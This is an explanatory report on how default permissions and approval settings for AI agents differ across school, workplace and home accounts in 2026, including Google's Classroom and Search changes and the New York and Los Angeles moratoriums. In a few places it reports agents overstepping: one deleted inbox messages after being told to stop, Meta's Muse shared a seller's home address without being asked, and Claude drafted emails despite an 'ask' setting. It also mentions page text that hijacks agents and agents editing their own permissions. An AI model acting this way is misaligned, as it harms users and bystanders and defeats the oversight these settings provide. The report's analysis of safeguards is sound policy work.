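# How Default Permissions for AI Agents Should Differ Between Schools and Workplaces

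## What an agent's default permissions are and who can set them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in software on a person's behalf, such as browsing websites, sending messages, buying things, deleting files and submitting forms. A permission is a rule that determines whether the agent may take a certain kind of action or access a certain kind of data. Agents come with default permissions, which apply until someone with the power to change them does so.

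The provider, the company that makes the agent, chooses the initial settings. A school or an employer can then change many of them through its administrator, the person or office that controls accounts and devices. At home, the user or a parent decides. It is an open question whether pupils (learners under 18 at school), employees and private adults should all start with the same limits, and who should choose those limits. Schools have already faced a similar dispute over chatbots. Google turned on its Gemini chatbot by default for all students earlier in 2026, which surprised many districts, and announced in November that it would be off by default in Google Classroom (Meltzer, 2026, *Google promises to stop doing students’ homework for them*).

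### From answering to acting

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that the language model can call, such as one that searches the web or sends an email. When an instruction arrives, the runtime (the ordinary software around the model) gives the model the instruction, stored memory and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call. The runtime executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its limit on steps. A browser agent's tools operate websites, often inside a browser where the user has already signed in to email, bank and work accounts.

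A chatbot can write an email when asked. In an example from the University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, an agent also sends the email and monitors for replies. This difference matters most when something goes wrong, because a person can still ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, while an agent acts on its mistake. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, a campus advisory from June 2026, lists deleted files, changed grades and incorrect messages among the possible results, which often occur before anyone can step in.

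Telling an agent to be careful is weak protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Pirch and colleagues explain that written guidance only steers the model's output, and text that the model reads later can override it. A permission in the strict sense is a rule enforced by software between the model and its tools. The software checks each call, then forwards it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

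### The same instruction from three people

Suppose a 13-year-old on a school laptop, an employee on a company laptop, and an adult at home each tell a browser agent to "finish everything due by Friday".

Suppose the 13-year-old's agent opens the school's learning platform, where the pupil is already signed in, and finds a maths quiz, a history video, a short essay and a class discussion on the to-do list. The agent takes the quiz, plays the video, writes and submits the essay, and replies to two classmates under the pupil's name. Existing products can do all of this. The University of Missouri System describes one demonstration in which OpenAI's agent logged into the learning platform Canvas, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short submission, and another in which a similar tool found and completed the assignments that were due. IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary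 of a New York Times report, describes American students who hand over entire online courses, discussions included. The agent works under the student's own sign-in and looks like the student to the platform. This makes it very hard to detect, as Anthology, which makes the learning platform Blackboard, concedes in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy*. Most of these cases come from higher education, but in 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, Kirschenbaum, who teaches English at the University of Virginia, expects secondary schools to face the same thing.

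The pupil gets the marks without doing the practice, and the teacher sees a good quiz score and moves the class on. Two classmates have spent part of an evening arguing with the agent, which may also have read the class roster while using the platform.

The employee's agent searches the inbox, calendar, task tracker and shared drive, and finds a monthly report, a client quote and a timesheet to prepare, and a supplier's invoice to approve. Many employers would be glad to have the agent write the report. But sending the quote commits the company to a price, and approving the invoice spends its money. While gathering figures for the report, the agent may also open files about customers or colleagues that it doesn't need. The University of Kansas warns that agents can pass what they see on the screen to outside companies. A mistake would harm the employer first, then the client and the people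 named in the files, though the employee would have to explain it.

At home, an adult might ask an agent to pay an electricity bill, sign a consent form for a child's school trip, buy a birthday present, and negotiate the sale of a bicycle that the adult promised to sell by the weekend. The money and most of the data belong to the adult, but the child and the bicycle's buyer also have a stake. The bicycle sale is the risky task. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Muse, Meta's agent, gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge.

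Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Meta was still investigating the incident, and that Muse might have exceeded its permissions or acted on an authorization the seller had already given. The second possibility shows why permissions and requests need separate treatment. An agent with permission to send messages can still overreach, meaning that it goes beyond what the user asked for, by sending a message nobody requested. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems distinguish what the agent may do from what the user requested.

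The pupil's case is the reverse. An agent that writes the history essay does exactly what the pupil asked, without overreaching. If the school objects, it is objecting to the request. A safeguard that only keeps the agent to its user's instructions would not stop it from writing the essay.

### What a default can fix

The broadest setting is availability, which controls whether an account or device has the agent at all. If the school has left it off, pupils cannot use the agent on that account or device.

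Where an agent is turned on, a default can still limit which data and sites it can open. A school might close the learning platform to agents and leave the library catalogue open, and a company might close its personnel files. These limits cover cases that limits on actions cannot. Yan gives the example of opening a bank record, which is only a read, the mildest thing an agent does, but the information is sensitive. A rule that stopped the agent from paying, sending and deleting would still allow it to open the record.

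Permissions also cover which actions an agent can take. An agent might be allowed to read the to-do list and draft an essay but not to submit one. In a study of how people set such limits, Yan grouped actions by consequences that someone without technical training can recognise (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, reading private information), because it is often unclear from a tool's name what the tool does.

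The remaining setting is when the agent must stop and ask. It largely determines the agent's autonomy, which is how much the agent does before a person must approve or can intervene. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent makes changes itself but needs confirmation for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without asking. The rules at "approve" depend on location as well as action. The agent can edit files in the user's project folders without a prompt, but must always ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. One reason is that the agent could otherwise change its own permissions by editing its configuration file, which would make those permissions a poor limit.

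A school that wants to keep the agent from doing the history essay has at least four options. It can switch the agent off, keep it out of the platform, forbid it to submit work, or require a click before submission. These options leave the pupil with very different amounts of help, and only switching the agent off stops the pupil from pasting in an essay it drafted.

### Who has the power to set it

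The law can require or forbid particular permission settings for an agent. Within those limits, the provider chooses the initial settings, the administrator adjusts them for a school or company, and a parent may adjust them for a child. The user can change only the settings that the others have left open.

A layer can either lock a setting for the layer below it or only suggest one. Google's Chrome browser, which both schools and companies manage centrally, supports both. Administrators can mark some policies as "recommended", which lets users override them, according to *Policy Settings in Chrome*, the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Mandatory policies override users' preferences. The documentation also describes an attribute that makes a default mandatory for managed users (those whose accounts come from their school or employer) on Chrome's own operating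 system, unless someone explicitly sets another value. A pupil then cannot change the provider's default, even though nobody at the school chose it.

According to Google's *Understand Chrome policy management*, when policies conflict, rules set on the device override rules attached to the user's account by default. Someone who signs in with Company B's account on a machine that Company A manages gets Company A's rules wherever the two conflict. Administrators can set different values for different departments or let a department inherit the general one, so a school can set different rules for its teachers and its 13-year-olds.

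A floor is a minimum protection that schools, employers, parents and users cannot remove, so only the law or the provider can set one. A school's ban on using an agent to submit work is a lock rather than a floor, because pupils cannot lift it but the school can.

A parent's place in this order depends on whose computer or account the agent runs on. On a family computer, a parent does roughly what an administrator does at a company. On a school account, the school is the administrator, and the parent has only the say that the school, the provider or the law grants. Meltzer reports that American parents are demanding more control over how their children use technology at school, and that the Trump administration is considering a rule, from the top layer, that would require schools to adopt limits or let parents opt out as a condition of internet subsidies.

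The provider also decides which settings exist. Under Google's November changes, a district's administrator can keep AI off school devices, but only by giving up Google Search as well. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said AI is too deeply integrated into Search to be turned off. Eisha Buch of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, called this a "choice that isn't really a choice".

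### Three ways to decide on an action

Yan finds three methods in current products for deciding whether an agent can go ahead with each action during a task, and later tests them against one another.

The agent can ask the user to approve every action. This keeps a person in charge of each step but produces many prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that how closely people watch an agent depends on the task's perceived risk, their trust in the agent, time, and fatigue. Alternatively, a model can review the actions automatically. This spares the user the prompts, but the user may not learn what the reviewer allowed or why.

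Someone can also write standing rules in advance. An allow rule lets a kind of action run, a never rule blocks it, and an ask rule sends it to a person. Rules can start as plain-language requests. In Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026), a proposed access-control system, a user can type a request to grant calendar access for July. The system turns the request into a formal permission, which the user checks before it takes effect. Standing rules may not suit situations that arise after they are written. They can also overlap, so removing one AC4A permission won't end access if another still covers it. An ask rule still requires prompting a person for a decision when the action comes up.

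How well that prompt works as a check depends on who answers it. At home, the person who approves a payment is usually spending their own money. At work, the employee approves it and the company pays. On the school laptop, a 13-year-old who has just asked the agent for an essay also decides whether the agent should submit it. User approval is a reasonable check on an agent that overreaches, but it does little to stop a pupil from misusing one. To do that, the school would have to send the prompt to someone else or use a never rule.

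### What the commercial agents were missing

The fullest comparison of how agents handle these decisions is Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They reviewed 21 proposed systems, nearly all from research papers, and then tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They focused on permissions that individual users can set, rather than one policy for everybody. A single policy might, for example, let passport details go only to recognised airlines. That wouldn't suit a traveller who books through a small agency, or one who never wants the details shared.

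The researchers used fresh accounts, granted access to a test mailbox or a folder where the product allowed it, and gave each agent tasks under every available setting. Then they revoked the access and tried the tasks again. Most products relied on one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automatic review that the user could barely see or control.

ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action under a permission policy, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and freely accessed Gmail there. Claude offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval", but under "Needs approval" it sometimes created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic, the provider. They found no way to turn off the hidden review that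 allowed this, short of cutting off the tool. In Claude Cowork, users could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session did not have access, but the old one kept it if the user reopened it. Codex did better because its automatic reviewer was visible and off by default, although users could only switch it on for all tools at once.

These findings concern closed products that change quickly, so a particular fault may no longer exist. They still matter to anyone who sets defaults for others because, for example, an employer that locks the outgoing email setting to "ask" is relying on the agent to ask.

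The commercial agents did better than the research proposals in one respect: they mostly let users change permissions later, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly did. The proposals were designed to spare users work, state rules precisely and enforce them predictably, but none fully achieved all three. Most of those that named a threat covered the agent's own errors or hidden text on a web page that hijacks the agent. Only one, GuardAgent, considered a malicious user. That gap matters for schools because, although a 13-year-old using an agent for an essay is not usually malicious, the school faces a similar problem in that it wants to limit what the person instructing the agent can do with it.

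## What the defaults are in late 2026

Between March and August 2026, Google changed the default for Gemini in Classroom from adults only to all ages. In November it announced that it would turn it off for pupils again. Gemini in Classroom answers questions and makes study material, so it is closer to a chatbot than to an agent. But administrators control it from the same console as Google's agents, and the dispute over it illustrates what happens when a provider changes a default for millions of pupils at once.

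### Gemini in Classroom from March to October

On 14 March, according to Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, a help page for school administrators, only users whom the school had designated as 18 or over could use the feature, which excluded pupils. It was on by default for those users, so teachers had access unless an administrator turned it off.

In August Google opened Gemini to everyone, and by the 24th it said the default was on for users of all ages. Kitson (2026) reported in *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* that pupils got a Gemini tab that suggested prompts for their class and assignment and could make study guides, practice quizzes and flashcards from their course materials.

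Pupils see the tab only if the Classroom setting is on and the school has turned on the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook (also known as NotebookLM). Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* points out that the change therefore reached only schools that had already given pupils one of these services.

Google also left the tab off wherever an administrator had previously turned it off for pupils. But schools that had relied on Google's age limit had never needed to turn it off, so their pupils got the tab if they already had the Gemini app.

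Common Sense Media noted that several administrators told the New York Times they learned of the change only afterwards. Google responded that a June blog post had given schools time to prepare and that administrators can turn Gemini off whenever they like, according to Education Week (2026). Administrators do have that control, but a district that missed the blog post had the tab by default.

Critics objected to the product as well as to the notice. In January, Common Sense Media had rated the school version of the Gemini app "High Risk", partly because it treats a sixth grader, who is about 11, the same as a high school senior. In October, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Google to ask why school devices had AI features on by default. New York and Los Angeles had by then announced their own restrictions.

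### The November plan and the tie to Search

On 3 November Google announced that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be off for K-12 student accounts (kindergarten to the end of high school) until an administrator turns them on. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post in which the company said it acted after "listening to schools, teachers, leading researchers, and policymakers". Kitson reported a later statement in which Google acknowledged the worry that students use AI to shortcut schoolwork and said the changes gave schools "more choice, not less".

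The plan has not taken effect. Google told AFP that it would begin in the United States and then extend the controls worldwide, but that it had no date yet. *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) puts the start in early 2027. Until then the August default applies, so pupils still start with the tab if their school has Gemini on and has never changed the Classroom setting.

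Search is the contentious part. Google included it because, as Phillips said, AI is now built into the search engine. If a school bans AI, pupils will see a message from their school that Search is unavailable.

It is not entirely clear which AI tools a school must allow to keep Search. According to Kitson, schools cannot have Search without its AI features, but they might still be able to leave the separate Gemini chatbot off. McNeal describes a stricter rule, under which schools that restrict Google's AI tools also lose Search. Google has promised schools more details before the rollout.

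Either way, some schools will no longer be able to keep Google's search engine while blocking its AI features, because Google's plan has no setting for search without AI. New York City had already disabled the Gemini chatbot and AI Mode, the conversational form of Search, on pupils' Chromebooks while keeping the search engine. It had also asked Google to remove AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that Los Angeles blocks those summaries with another company's app.

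Tying Search to its AI features also makes "off by default" weaker than it sounds. A school that does nothing under the new plan loses Search, so most administrators will probably have to open the console and choose a setting. The quickest way to get Search back is to accept the AI features.

Critics have mostly objected to Google making the choice. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused the company of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". In *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026), a critic of education technology could see the business reason for the tie but not the learning reason. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reported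 that by late November some districts were considering dropping Google's products entirely unless it offered a permanent way around the AI features. Not all of these districts oppose AI, and Los Angeles told AFP that it believes AI can improve teaching if schools introduce it carefully.

Google is adding a different kind of limit for schools that do turn Search on. When its systems detect certain requests for homework help, such as a pasted physics problem or a book report, Search will take the pupil through the work in steps and withhold the answer. Google planned to pilot this in selected American schools in November. The limit responds to what the pupil asks for, which is the problem in the history essay example, but it works only inside Search.

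### Google's agents on school and company accounts

Google has been slower to give managed accounts software that can act for users. Its closest equivalent to the agent on the 13-year-old's laptop is auto browse, part of the Gemini assistant in the Chrome browser. The user assigns a multi-step task, and Gemini carries it out in the browser's tabs. With the user's permission, it can also sign in to sites using passwords from Google Password Manager.

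According to Google's administrator page *Gemini in Chrome*, as of 25 May 2026, Chrome allows Gemini by default unless the administrator has set the general policy on generative AI to forbid it, though the Gemini app must also be on. In May, Google did not offer auto browse to any managed users, whether pupils, teachers or employees.

Chrome already had controls for auto browse, with one policy for whether Gemini may act on the web and two more for lists of allowed and blocked sites. Once auto browse reaches managed accounts, a school could use the site lists to keep the agent out of the learning platform. But the lists cannot let the agent read a student's to-do list while blocking it from submitting an essay, because both happen on the same platform.

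Workspace Studio lets people build automated "flows" across Google's office software. In April 2026, Google barred users designated as under 18 from the product's AI features. Administrators can turn Workspace Studio on or off for everyone, for a department or for a chosen group, but Google mentioned no exception that would let schools lift the age limit. Of Google's settings, this limit comes closest to a minimum protection that schools can't remove. However, Google's education products take a user's age group from the school's own age settings, so a school that labels a 15-year-old as an adult effectively removes the limit for that student.

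Turning off Workspace Studio for a user immediately stops the flows that user owns. The user still receives messages, calendar invitations and file updates from other people's flows, so a teacher's automation can reach a pupil who doesn't have Workspace Studio.

Companies start with much more open defaults. By default, people with Workspace accounts can use the agents in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for organisations, and those agents can request access to any Workspace data, according to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents* (23 June 2026). Requesting access doesn't grant it, but this default is still far from least privilege, the security principle of giving a person or program only the access its task needs.

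An administrator can get closer to that principle by turning all agents off and then allowing selected ones, because settings for individual agents override the general rule. The administrator can also keep agents available but block their access to Workspace data, though the employee who wants a monthly report might then have an agent that can write but cannot find the figures. If a company keeps the default settings, its agents can request personnel files.

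### A teenager's own ChatGPT account

OpenAI launched a separate version of its chatbot for under-18s on 18 August. OpenAI places users in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026). Protections against content on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex are on from the start. OpenAI also added homework reminders. When a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT suggests Study Mode, which uses guiding questions and small steps.

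The settings for agents are more permissive. A parent with a linked account sees two switches for internet access in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's productivity agent. "Codex network access" lets code that the agent runs connect to websites and other online services. "Cloud browser" lets the agent visit public websites in a browser that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed both as on by default on 1 December. Its 28 October version and Engadget's September article *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* list the same defaults.

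The setting that starts every new chat in Study Mode is off by default. "Study hours", which do the same on a schedule, and "quiet hours", which block ChatGPT at set times, are also off. A teenager whose parent accepts all the defaults has the agent's browser on and Study Mode off. The homework reminders still appear, but Engadget points out that a teenager can ignore them.

The agent may not be able to take the maths quiz, because OpenAI describes the cloud browser as visiting public websites, and a school's learning platform normally requires a sign-in. But a teenager could still have the agent research the history essay on the open web, and the browser setting doesn't depend on whether the research is for homework.

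#### What a linked parent can switch off

A parent and teenager have to link their accounts before any of these switches become available. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept. The parent can then turn off the agent's network access, its cloud browser, voice, image generation, saved memories, the health feature, and the use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models. All of these are on by default, although memories and health depend on region or availability. The teenager cannot reverse the parent's choices while the accounts are linked.

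The two agent switches block less than they appear to. Turning off Codex network access stops only the agent's code from going online. Search, plugins, connected apps and the cloud browser still work. Engadget's guide describes that switch as controlling whether ChatGPT Work can reach public websites and other online services, so a parent might think one switch was enough. Even with both off, plugins and connected apps still work. Quiet hours are the only listed control that stops ChatGPT Work altogether, and they stop the rest of ChatGPT too.

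Some changes apply only to new conversations, so older ones can keep their previous settings, much as old Claude Cowork sessions kept their access to a folder. Parents can also ask ChatGPT to change some settings for them. ChatGPT shows the change and waits for the parent to select "Allow", which amounts to an ask rule for changing permissions.

A parent who leaves the agent on cannot watch what it does, because linking accounts gives no access to conversations, history or live activity. OpenAI sends parents safety notifications in limited cases, but the ones about disordered eating cover only ordinary chats, not ChatGPT Work or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

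The larger weakness is that either side can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent gets a notice and can no longer manage the settings. For the health feature, OpenAI states that unlinking removes a parent's restriction. So a teenager cannot turn the cloud browser back on against a parent's wishes while the accounts are linked, but can end the parent's control of that setting by unlinking them. The controls also end when the teenager turns 18.

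Engadget reports that child safety experts think the default restrictions do not go far enough. Much of their concern is about memory, which Josh Golin of Fairplay, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, called one of "the most attachment-driving design features" of ChatGPT. The guide advises parents to turn memory off and to stop OpenAI from training on their child's conversations. But it says most teenagers are unlikely to use the agent, ChatGPT Work, and suggests that parents can probably ignore both of its switches for now. That may have been a reasonable guess about teenagers in September, but parents who follow the advice leave the agent on OpenAI's default settings.

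OpenAI presents the teen version as a product for outside the classroom. For schools, it offers ChatGPT for Teachers, which the institution manages, and says educators should stay in control of AI in classrooms. The parental controls belong to the personal account, so schools have no role in setting them.

### Agents for employees and for adults at home

OpenAI's workplace defaults treat reading and changing things differently. As of June 2026, its *Workspace agents security overview* says that agents set up inside an organisation's ChatGPT workspace need a person's approval by default for any action that can write to another system. In the employee's case, the client quote and the invoice approval should therefore wait until someone has looked at them.

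The agent's author controls the approval setting and can change the default, although an administrator decides which apps and actions the workspace offers and the connected systems apply their own access rules. An employer that wants every quote checked therefore cannot assume that the default is still in place.

The defaults are looser for reading. An agent can draw on its instructions, attached files, connected apps, memory if it is turned on and, if the agent runs in the messaging service Slack, the context of the channel. How much it can read depends mainly on which connections the administrator has enabled and what the connected systems allow. The default approval step would apply to the invoice, but not to the agent opening a customer's file while looking for figures.

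Users can give OpenAI's newer agents, called Dots, standing responsibilities that they keep working on between conversations. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. They were also available on the Pro, Business Standard and Business Premium plans, and "enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise", according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. An employee whose company uses ChatGPT Enterprise may therefore have access because nobody turned Dots off, while an adult at home gets access by choosing a paid plan.

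OpenAI gives examples of what a Dot does unprompted. It notices that an internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. It sees that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It can also spot a clash in the rota for a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. In the United States, Plus and Pro subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

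Overreach is harder to judge when an agent acts without being asked. If someone asks an agent to pay the electricity bill and it also changes the tariff, it has plainly gone too far. But a Dot is meant to find ways to help before anyone asks, so there may be no request to compare its action with. That makes the approval step more important, and in OpenAI's examples it comes before the refund and the purchase. It is less clear whether a Dot would need approval to move a volunteer's shift, which costs no money but can spoil their weekend. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, which will give them another way to deal with people who never chose to use a Dot.

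*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes the competition between Dots and Meta's Muse, the agent that gave out the Marketplace seller's address. When Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's Claude in May and June, it offered individuals "allow", "ask" and "never" settings, but it did not always ask when set to "ask".

### Who starts with what

| Person and account | Starting setting, with the month it applied | Who can change it |
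|---|---|---|
| Pupil, school Google account | Gemini in Classroom on if the school has the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook on (August), with a change to off planned for early 2027. Auto browse unavailable (May). No AI features in Workspace Studio (April). | The administrator for Gemini in Classroom. Google for the other two. |
| Teacher, school Google account | Gemini in Classroom on, under the same condition (August). Auto browse unavailable (May). | The administrator for Gemini in Classroom. Google for auto browse. |
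| Employee, company account | Gemini Enterprise agents on and able to request any Workspace data (June). ChatGPT workspace agents need approval to write (June). Dots on in ChatGPT Enterprise (December). | The administrator for Google's agents. The agent's author for approvals in ChatGPT. |
| Teenager at home, ChatGPT for Teens | The agent's cloud browser and network access on. Study Mode off for new chats (December). | A linked parent, until either side unlinks. |
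| Adult at home, ChatGPT Plus or Pro | Dots available. In the US, purchases can go to the user for approval (December). | The user. |

The widest gap in the table is between two accounts that the same 15-year-old might hold. Their school Google account had no AI features in Workspace Studio in April and no auto browse in May, while their personal ChatGPT account in December starts with an agent that can browse public websites.

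These are different companies' products at different times of year, so the gap is not evidence that either company has decided to trust teenagers more at home. Google also withheld auto browse from employees, so its absence was not specifically a protection for pupils. Of the limits on agents in the table, only Workspace Studio's depends on age.

The adult products also have separate permissions for reading and acting, which the teenager's settings lack. An employee's ChatGPT agent can read without asking but needs approval to write, and a Dot can look into a refund but needs approval to request it. A parent can only turn the teenager's cloud browser on or off, with no setting that lets the agent look things up for the history essay but not submit a form.

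## The view that pupils' agents should be off because the work is the point

Most current defaults depend on the type of account or action. The first of the five views on how to set them starts from the purpose of the task.

An employer asks for a monthly report because somebody needs the report, so if an agent writes a good one, the employer has what it wanted. A teacher who sets a history essay doesn't need the essay, and probably nobody will read it again after it is marked. The teacher sets it so that the pupil will find the evidence, choose between explanations and put them in order. If an agent does all that, the assignment hasn't served its purpose.

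The argument for keeping pupils' agents off applies even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an agent opens only the files it needs, writes an accurate essay and submits it on time. In a workplace that would be a success. A limit based only on danger would allow it, because submitting an essay is no more dangerous than submitting a timesheet. So the default should depend on the purpose of the setting as well as the danger of the action. An agent that can do people's work for them should start switched off where they do that work to learn from it.

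*AI Browsers and Agentic AI*, guidance from McMaster University in Canada, applies this reasoning to agents. Instructors often set online quizzes as practice, and a student who has an agent take them may look successful but be less ready for a supervised exam. The university suggests that instructors ask students, "What would you lose by automating this task?", a question that an employee filling in a timesheet could fairly answer with "nothing".

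People can agree that the work is the point without wanting agents off. In *Addressing the Reality Gap*, Fournier and Łodzikowski (2026) argue that any use of agents in education must pass a test of "mission alignment", meaning it must serve the educational mission and values such as equity and privacy. Fournier works for Imagine Learning, an education company, and they propose the test as a way to plan how schools use agents. The case for turning agents off also depends on whether doing the task teaches pupils something they would otherwise miss, which is a question for studies of learning.

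### New York's moratorium

Of the places that cite this argument, New York City has gone furthest. On 2 September 2026 it announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from 2-K (age two) through 8th grade (age 13 or 14). The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Mayor Mamdani said children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". Robert Jackson, a state senator who supported the decision, warned that a machine producing an answer is not the same as a child working one out.

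The policy bans all software that gives these pupils access to generative AI. It doesn't name agents, but the ban would include a browser agent built on a language model. The 13-year-old with work due by Friday would normally be in 7th or 8th grade and could not use one at school.

High schools get a limited exception. At most 50,000 pupils, in no more than five classes per school, can take part in five pilots under a trained teacher's supervision. New York City says it chose tools that keep the student as "the primary thinker". One of them, a maths program called Edia, guides pupils through problems and has them explain their reasoning. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* limits Edia to 20 minutes a week, "in-class practice only, never homework".

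Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons and handle administrative work, but not to grade, monitor behaviour or decide a pupil's placement or graduation. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* highlights the contrast between pupils and teachers in its title. The contrast makes sense on the purpose argument, because teachers write lesson plans for the class to use, not for practice. It looks unfair if the worry is that AI is dangerous.

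Some of the ban goes beyond what the argument supports. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) reports that the city is also turning off the AI features in about 38 other educational products, including the reading program Amira Learning. A program that coaches a child through a page leaves the reading to the child, so the purpose argument gives no clear reason to remove it. Mamdani had other reasons. He said families deserve to know that technology companies won't mine their children's data, and he contrasted the companies, whose purpose is profit, with the schools, whose purpose is "our students".

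### Los Angeles and its reasons

Later the same day, Los Angeles Unified disclosed that it had blocked generative AI on district laptops and tablets for all of its estimated 378,000 pupils. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that the block also applies on a pupil's own device while the pupil is signed in to a district profile, though a pupil can avoid it by signing out. Under the previous rule, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after completing lessons on digital citizenship.

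Senior administrators made the change on their own authority, and the elected school board's members learned of it in a committee meeting. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that the administrators were acting in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. Teachers can still use AI on district devices. Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, told Dale that the aim was to "keep teaching and learning at the center of our decision", but called AI an emerging technology and said the district would adapt. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions apply while the district reviews instructional use and safeguards.

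That is mostly an argument for caution. The argument that the work is the point would hold for as long as teachers set essays in order to teach, but both cities have adopted temporary measures while they gather advice. New York expects recommendations in April 2027, and the Los Angeles committee is due to report by the end of the school year. Los Angeles said in November that it would also survey parents, pupils and staff (Yu, 2026, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*). Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, broadly agreed with the restrictions but didn't expect the pause to last forever.

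### Parents, teachers and state legislatures

Both cities had banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and moved away from the bans within the year. The difference by 2026 was organised pressure. In March, New York proposed a traffic-light system that would have left most decisions about pupils' use to individual teachers. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the backlash that led the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, to admit that the draft had "missed the mark".

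The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of teachers, students and parents, welcomed the new policy but still objects to the high-school pilots and wants tighter limits on staff. Some of its members belong to a caucus within the city's teachers' union. The union's president, Michael Mulgrew, praised the limits on screen time but said the AI policy "leaves many questions unanswered", according to Izaguirre (2026), in *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*.

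In Los Angeles, speakers from the parent and teacher group Schools Beyond Screens came to the committee meeting to ask for a moratorium but had to rewrite their speeches as thank-yous. Fairplay's *Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026) goes further and calls for a five-year national ban on generative AI products in schools. Sequeira (2026) reports in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* that about half the candidates in November's Chicago school board election had signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

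These groups are concerned about safety, mental health and corporate influence as well as the purpose of schoolwork. Many teachers share the concern about schoolwork's purpose. *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Walker, 2026) reports an NPR/Ipsos poll in which 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said it makes it harder to tell what students know.

Utah has come closest to writing the argument into law. The Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026), in effect since July, require the state board of education to publish a model AI policy. Under that policy, pupils must submit work that reflects their own knowledge, skill and understanding, and may not use generative AI to complete academic work "unless an educator authorizes the use for a specific instructional purpose". The policy must also encourage teachers to use AI. Districts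 have until July 2027 to adopt the model or an amended version, after which the model applies by default to any that have not.

The policy must encourage a reduction in "student and educator workload" through AI, which fits badly with the rest. Reducing a teacher's workload may have no downside, but whether a pupil benefits depends on which work is removed.

Utah's approach is unusual. By 10 June, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) had counted 71 bills on AI in the classroom in 27 states. Eleven had become law, and several of those require schools to teach pupils about AI. Oklahoma's new law lets parents opt their children out of AI tools, so children can use them unless their parents object. A South Carolina bill would require parents' written consent first, so the tools would be off by default. Both leave the choice to parents, regardless of the task's purpose.

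The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the education law* (2025), a bill that Assemblymember Robert Carroll introduced, would ban AI in classrooms before ninth grade, except for diagnosis and for teaching pupils with disabilities. The ban covers AI "used in classrooms" without specifying who uses it, so it could also cover a teacher's use during a lesson. The bill restricts AI by grade and place, whereas the argument that the work is the point would restrict it by the purpose of the work.

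### Cases that separate purpose from age

Schoolchildren are young and are at school to learn, so we can't tell from their case alone whether age or learning justifies keeping their agents off by default. Comparing them with adult learners helps to separate the two reasons.

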